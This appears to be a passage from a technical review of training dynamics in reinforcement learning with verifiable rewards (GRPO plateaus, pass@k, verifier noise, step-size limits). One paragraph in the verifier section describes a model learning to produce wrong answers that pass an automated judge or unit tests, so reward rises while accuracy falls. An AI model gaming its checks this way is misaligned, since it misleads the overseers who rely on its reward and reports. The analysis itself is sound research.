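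Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a problem with a constant success rate of 0.2% has a 60% probability of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the model was trained only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers were wrong. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. These updates could only make the sampled mistakes less likely, so they may have led the model to try a wider range of solutions without teaching it any particular one.

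The method they developed from this idea, which concentrates updates on unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, it matched the base model or beat it by at most 0.4 points. These results are stronger evidence that losses at large k can be avoided than that the model gained much new ability.

The scoring rule affects results here too. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model scored higher on every test, and trained models' scores also rose.

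Two other replies involve changing the training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the developers of ProRL argue that much longer training lets a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model does not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher helps with problems near or beyond the model's limit before reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher brings in outside information, this is poor evidence about what reward alone can do. DELTA is the better test of that because its model received no worked solutions.

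### Jumps on single problems

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for sudden changes on individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten consecutive steps, with eight answers per problem at each step. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct. They then restarted training several times from the step where the most problems went from unsolved to solved. Each restart used the same weights, optimizer state and data order, so only the random sampling of answers differed.

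They report two such replays, each averaged over three runs.

| | First replay | Second replay |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems, unsolved to solved | 120 | 117.7 |
| Training problems, solved to unsolved | 116 | 102.7 |
| Net change | +4 | +15 |
| Math-Beyond (134 unsolved at the start), unsolved to solved | 12 | 8.3 |
| Math-Beyond, solved to unsolved | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Zhu and colleagues call the first replay the good one because more problems went from unsolved to solved. On the training problems, however, the second replay had the larger net gain because fewer problems went from solved back to unsolved.

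The near balance between the two directions suggests that many of these moves did not reflect learning. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% has about an even chance of producing no correct answers in 64 attempts. If an unchanged model were tested twice, the problem would move from unsolved to solved about one time in four, and from solved to unsolved just as often. Requiring at least five correct answers out of 64 to count a problem as solved would help, because chance alone would then move a problem from zero correct answers to solved at most about 1% of the time, whatever its constant success rate.

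Zhu and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was about to start solving a problem. They measured the number of plausible next tokens as the exponential of the model's entropy, then divided the average over the first fifth of an answer by the average over the whole answer. This ratio tended to be higher in wrong answers to problems the model later solved, meaning that more of the model's uncertainty came early in those answers.

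A separate test on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model used a similar measure over the first half of each answer. When a problem that moved was paired with one that didn't, the one that moved had the higher value 60.8% of the time (95% interval 53.2 to 68.1%), compared with 50% by chance. The signal is therefore real but weak. It may also identify problems the model already had a small chance of solving, since a model that tries several openings will occasionally find a good one.

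Zhu and colleagues built the signal into a training method. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the method penalizes those with high early uncertainty more heavily. Its pass@256 was 80.0% on AIME24, compared with 70.0% for GRPO, and 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.7%. These are differences of three problems and two problems. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training goes beyond the base model, the method scored 35.9%, GRPO 33.7%, and the untrained model 39.8%, so the sharpening view still holds on that test. Zhu and colleagues repeated the evaluations in one comparison but not the training runs, so differences of two or three problems remain uncertain.

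Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if many individual problems jump. Suppose 1,000 problems each go from never solved to always solved, at random times spread over 500 steps. About two problems jump at each step, so average accuracy rises by about 0.2 percentage points per step, in nearly a straight line. Problems that the model stops solving flatten the line further. In the first replay, about 236 training problems changed status, but the number solved rose by only four.

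The average jumps only when many problems become solvable at about the same time. HAS is designed to make this possible, because all its puzzles need the same method and a model that finds it can solve almost all of them. A mixed set of mathematics questions needs many methods, which a model would probably learn at different times. The gradual accuracy curves in the Tina runs are therefore compatible with abrupt learning on individual questions. The training logs can't be used to check this, since most questions appear only once or twice, with four answers each time. Sampling 64 answers per question from each public checkpoint and applying the five-answer rule would test it directly.

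## Why gradual learning can produce a steep curve

Under GRPO, a single unchanging rule can produce a success rate that stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then climbs steeply, as in the DELTA puzzles. A curve with this shape need not mean that something in the learning process changed when the climb began.

### One question and one probability

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and training can adjust only one number, *z*, which sets that probability:

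*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

This *z* is the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 at a success rate of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001.

With many sampled answers, GRPO's advantages, √((1−*p*)/*p*) for correct answers and −√(*p*/(1−*p*)) for wrong ones, push *z* upward at an average rate of η·√(*p*(1−*p*)), where η is the size of the learning steps. A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1−*p*) times as much, so the success rate follows

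d*p*/d*t* = η·[*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this equation and solve it exactly. The time taken to rise from one success rate to another is 2/η times the increase in (2*p* − 1)/√(*p*(1−*p*)). The table gives times in units of 1/η.

| Success rate | Time | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 180 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 20 | 4.6 |
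| 0.5 to 0.9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 14 | 2.4 |

The success rate takes about 205 units to reach 90%, and it stays below 1% for the first 180. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only 11 units. On an ordinary plot this looks like a long plateau followed by a jump, although the equation is the same throughout.

### The same curve in log-odds

When a model's success rate rises from 0.01% to 50%, half of the increase in log-odds has occurred by the time the rate reaches 1%. The odds of success have risen a hundredfold by then, but the curve on an accuracy plot is still close to zero.

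Even if log-odds rose at a constant speed, converting them to probability would produce a logistic curve, the S-shape that Nimmaturi and colleagues fitted to total reward. GRPO exaggerates the bend because its push on the log-odds is 50 times weaker at a success rate of 0.0001 than at 0.5. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) derives the same weight, √(*p*(1−*p*)), for each question. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so its weight is *p*(1−*p*), and the first row of the table grows from 180 units to about 9,900.

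Log-odds are also a natural scale for models with more than one parameter. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove that one small update changes the log-odds of success by the step size times an alignment term, plus an error that grows with the square of the step size. The alignment term measures how well the update points from the model's wrong answers toward its correct ones.

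The equation assumes an unlimited number of answers per question, so it understates how long the plateau lasts. In a real run, a group with no correct answer contributes nothing to the update. With 16 answers per question and a success rate of 0.0001, the average update is about 26 times weaker than in the equation. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 then takes about 2,600 units instead of 180, while going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes only about 33 instead of 20. Chance also matters more, because the first few successes can come early or late.

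Heckel and colleagues tested whether the weak push on hard questions holds back training in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model that initially solved about 2.5% of their arithmetic puzzles. With GRPO, accuracy reached about 74% after 150 to 200 steps and then levelled off, although some puzzles still had very low success rates. With weightings that keep a strong push on such puzzles, accuracy reached about 80%. The same change made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the Tina starting model, on a set of mathematics questions. This fits the equation, because that model began training at an average success rate of 30 to 40%, past the plateau.

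The equation therefore gives no reason to expect a delayed jump in average accuracy in the Tina runs. It also can't explain their turning points, because its right-hand side is never negative, so a success rate that follows it can't fall. It could account for a fast early rise in the format reward, but the later reversal must have another cause.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A scorer that accepts only a complete solution adds another bend to the curve. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

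| Accuracy per step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and counts as solved only if every step is correct. Raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 then adds 11 points to the score, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 70. The rise is real, since the model does complete more problems, but its steepness depends on the all-or-nothing scoring.

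This calculation was central to a dispute about large language models. Wei and colleagues had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and models above some size suddenly showed. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted continuous measures instead, and that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

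Hong and Hong reply by looking for jumps in continuous measures, but their experiment, discussed below, is weaker evidence than they suggest. A simpler reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program that gets 19 of its 20 steps right usually doesn't work, so a steep rise in working programs is important even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

The 2023 argument also applies only partly to reinforcement learning. It concerned finished models, and plotting a finished model's results differently does not change the model. In RLVR, the all-or-nothing score is also the reward, so it affects how fast the model learns. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, calculate this effect for problems that require *L* steps in a row:

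learning signal ∝ Δ^*L*·(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is roughly the model's accuracy on a single step. For 20 steps, the signal is about 25,000 times as strong at Δ = 0.9 as at Δ = 0.5, so the accuracy per step will itself improve very slowly at first and much faster later. A continuous measure can show a bend too, and this bend is a real change in the speed of learning.

### When a mixture of difficulties produces plateaus

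Huang and colleagues use this formula to prove when training on problems of different lengths will stall and jump. In their theorem, each problem gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model must apply the moves in order and report the final state. The order matters, and shortcuts to the right answer are rare. The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single move. Training adjusts only its attention, which must find the right move at each step. The reward is 1 for a correct final state and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm is REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. The training set is split equally among several problem lengths, each about *R* times the one before.

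The theorem concerns the time between solving 99% of problems at one length and solving 1% at the next. Write *d* for the number of possible states and *C* for a constant that measures how sharply the model's single-move skill separates the right state from the others. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a scale common to all cases, the times are:

- If *R* is very large (in the theorem, it grows with *d*), the plateau lasts about *d*^(*C*−1).
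- If *R* is a moderate constant of at least 2, the plateau lasts at most *d*^(*CR*/(*C*+*R*)−1).
- In both cases, the rise from 1% to 99% takes at most about as long as the new problem length.

With *d* = 100 and *C* = 5, the plateau is about 100 million for a very large *R*, and at most about 56 for *R* = 3. The underlying results are for very large *d*, so this example shows only how much the two cases differ.

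The plateau arises because problems of every length depend on the same attention setting. A longer problem lists more moves, which spreads the model's attention more thinly and lowers its accuracy per step. If the next length is only moderately longer, its signal becomes strong while the model is still learning from the shorter problems. If it is much longer, the model almost perfects the shorter problems before the longer ones produce a usable signal. The factor 1 − Δ is then close to zero for the shorter problems, so attention keeps improving, but extremely slowly.

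Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length. Trained only on five-digit numbers, the model stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 steps. Trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order of difficulty. With only three, six and nine digits, six-digit accuracy stalled for a long time and nine-digit accuracy never left zero. These runs support the claim that gaps in difficulty cause plateaus. They are weaker evidence that a jump follows, because accuracy on the hardest length never improved within the run.

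Whether learning is smooth or stalls depends on *R*, which the dataset fixes before training. An ordinary run doesn't cross the threshold in *R* between the two unless someone changes the mixture of questions. Only attention changes during the run, and it changes gradually, but a run on a dataset with large gaps can still contain plateaus and jumps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems differ in more than length, for example in the skills they require, so it is hard to assign an *R* to the Tina datasets.

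### When the verifier reverses learning

A verifier that makes enough mistakes can change the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues describe its errors with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The equation for one question becomes

d*p*/d*t* = η·(*J*/σ)·[*p*(1 − *p*)]²

where *J* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1 and the equation reduces to the earlier one. If *J* is positive, the success rate rises toward 1. If it is zero, the success rate has no tendency to move, and if it is negative, the success rate falls toward 0.

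Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupting the verdicts. Each row of the table averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
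| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose for every positive *J* and collapsed for the negative one, as the theory requires. The equation also explains why the two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is smaller when the verifier misses correct answers than when it accepts wrong ones, so learning is initially about 2.3 times as fast in the first case.

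The collapse was much faster than the equation predicts. If all the problems behaved like one problem with a 12.8% success rate, the fall to 0.16% should have taken nearly 2,000 times as long as the rise to 20.8% with a perfect verifier. In the experiment, both changes happened within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown past the token limit and scored zero even when they were on the way to a correct solution. This would lower *J* further, but it is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of learning than for its speed.

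In these runs, the error rates stayed fixed, so *J* never crossed zero during training. *J* can't become negative with an exact checker for mathematical answers, because such a checker accepts no wrong answers. Truncation lowers the true-positive rate, but not below zero. In the Tina runs that weight accuracy and format 2 to 1, the format reward doesn't reverse learning either, because a correct answer without tags earns 2 and a wrong answer with tags earns only 1.

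The false-positive rate is more plausibly able to overtake the true-positive rate when the scorer is an automated judge or a small set of unit tests. If the model learns to produce wrong answers that pass, the false-positive rate rises during the run. Once it exceeds the true-positive rate, accuracy should start to fall while the logged reward keeps rising. A format-only reward starts close to this threshold because it favors correct answers only if they happen to be better formatted than wrong ones.

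### When the steps are too large

Suk and Duan show that training can fail even with a perfect verifier and updates in the right direction. For a step of size η, the change in the log-odds of success is approximately

change = *a*·η − *b*·η²

Here *a* is the alignment term, and *b* is positive when the update affects wrong answers more unevenly than correct ones. They consider this likely in language models because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, a step of 0.05 raises the log-odds by 0.0025, while a step of 0.2 lowers them by 0.02. Repeating the larger step would make the model steadily worse.

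Learning provably converges when the step size stays below a limit proportional to *a*. In a specially constructed problem, a step size above a second limit drives the success rate to zero. The second limit is several hundred times the first, so the theorems show that a threshold exists but give only a wide range for it.

This threshold could matter within an ordinary run, because the safe step size shrinks as the model improves. In Suk and Duan's analysis, the safe step size is proportional to 1 − *p*, while GRPO's actual step is proportional to √(*p*(1−*p*)). The ratio of actual to safe step size therefore grows as √(*p*/(1−*p*)), so a learning rate that was safe early in training may be too high later. The ratio is 3 times as large at a 90% success rate as at 50%, and about 10 times as large at 99%.

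Suk and Duan suggest that this is why accuracy often levels off below 100%, but they have not tested that explanation. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they checked that accuracy rises with accumulated alignment but did not look for a collapse. Exceeding the safe limit removes the guarantee of improvement but doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. The failure they constructed doesn't depend on a high success rate.

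Even so, this threshold is the best match of the three for the Tina turn. If we treat correct formatting as a success rate, GRPO's step would be about 4.4 times as large relative to the safe limit at 95% as at 50%, while the Tina schedule only halves the learning rate by the end of training. The format reward could then climb quickly, come close to its maximum and become unstable, as Wang and colleagues describe. Hou's run at triple the learning rate also peaked and then fell.

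If this explanation is right, turning points should occur at similar format rates in different runs, even if they occur at different steps. Lowering the learning rate once the format reward is high should delay or remove the turn. The public logs are enough for a first check of the format rates, but the learning-rate test requires new runs.

### Small models outside reinforcement learning

Two studies measured small models closely enough to look for a gradual change beneath a sudden one. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close competitor, such as "longing" and "yearning". After every update, they computed a score from the model's word probabilities and the similarity of the words. In SmolLM-360M (360 million parameters), the score for "longing" barely moved for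 several steps and then jumped by 0.69 in a single step.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni call such jumps phantom transitions. A model gives each word a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. They conclude that the softmax created the discontinuity, because their measure of the logit gap between the two words changed by only 0.009 at the jump.

The reported numbers don't support that conclusion. The probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, an increase of 2.9 in log-odds, which softmax can't produce from a change of 0.009 in the true logits. The paper's measure leaves out the length of each word's vector and tracks only one competing word, so it can stay smooth while the actual logits jump.

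The comparison with LoRA is more informative. With full fine-tuning, nine of the ten sentences had sharp jumps in SmolLM-360M. With LoRA at the same learning rate, none did. LoRA may simply have learned too slowly, since "longing" didn't overtake its competitor within 50 steps. In Llama-3.2-1B, all ten jumps remained under LoRA, and some also appeared in the much smaller Pythia-70M. LoRA left the word vectors of these models frozen, so a rearrangement of those vectors can't have caused the jumps, though changes elsewhere in the network could have.

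The learning rate also affected the shape of the curve. In SmolLM-360M, one sentence improved gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. If RLVR behaves similarly, two runs could learn the same thing and differ only in how sudden the improvement looks.

Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. In all five runs, the average length of correctly spelled words in its output rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, changing sharply around steps 230 to 250. The number of different misspelled words peaked at about step 250 and then fell. The training loss stayed smooth throughout.

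They argue that several independent, continuous measures changed together, so the jump can't come from the choice of metric. But those measures use text that the model generated by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable character. If only two characters are plausible and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model switches from always picking the wrong one to always picking the right one. Even a continuous statistic computed from this text can therefore jump when the underlying probabilities change only slightly.

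Some of the measures are also not independent. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and calculated the ratio of variance to mean for the number of correct words and for the number of incorrect words. The two counts in each window add up to 21, so they always have the same variance. If words were correct independently of one another, the ratio would equal the share of incorrect words for the first count and the share of correct words for the second. As spelling improves, the first ratio must fall and the second must rise. Hong and Hong interpret these opposite changes as a sign of reorganization, but better spelling alone would produce them.

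Neither study can explain the Tina turn directly. The Tina logs record sampled answers, so the greedy-decoding effect doesn't apply, and a format reward averaged over 32 answers can't jump just because one token became slightly more probable than another. But researchers could still use the idea of measuring probabilities after every update. In a new Tina run, they could save a fixed set of partial answers that end just where the closing think tag belongs, and record the model's log-odds for that tag after each step. If the log-odds changed steadily through the turning point, the sharp bend in the format reward would come from the conversion to probabilities, the length cap or the scoring. If they changed abruptly, the model itself would have changed quickly.
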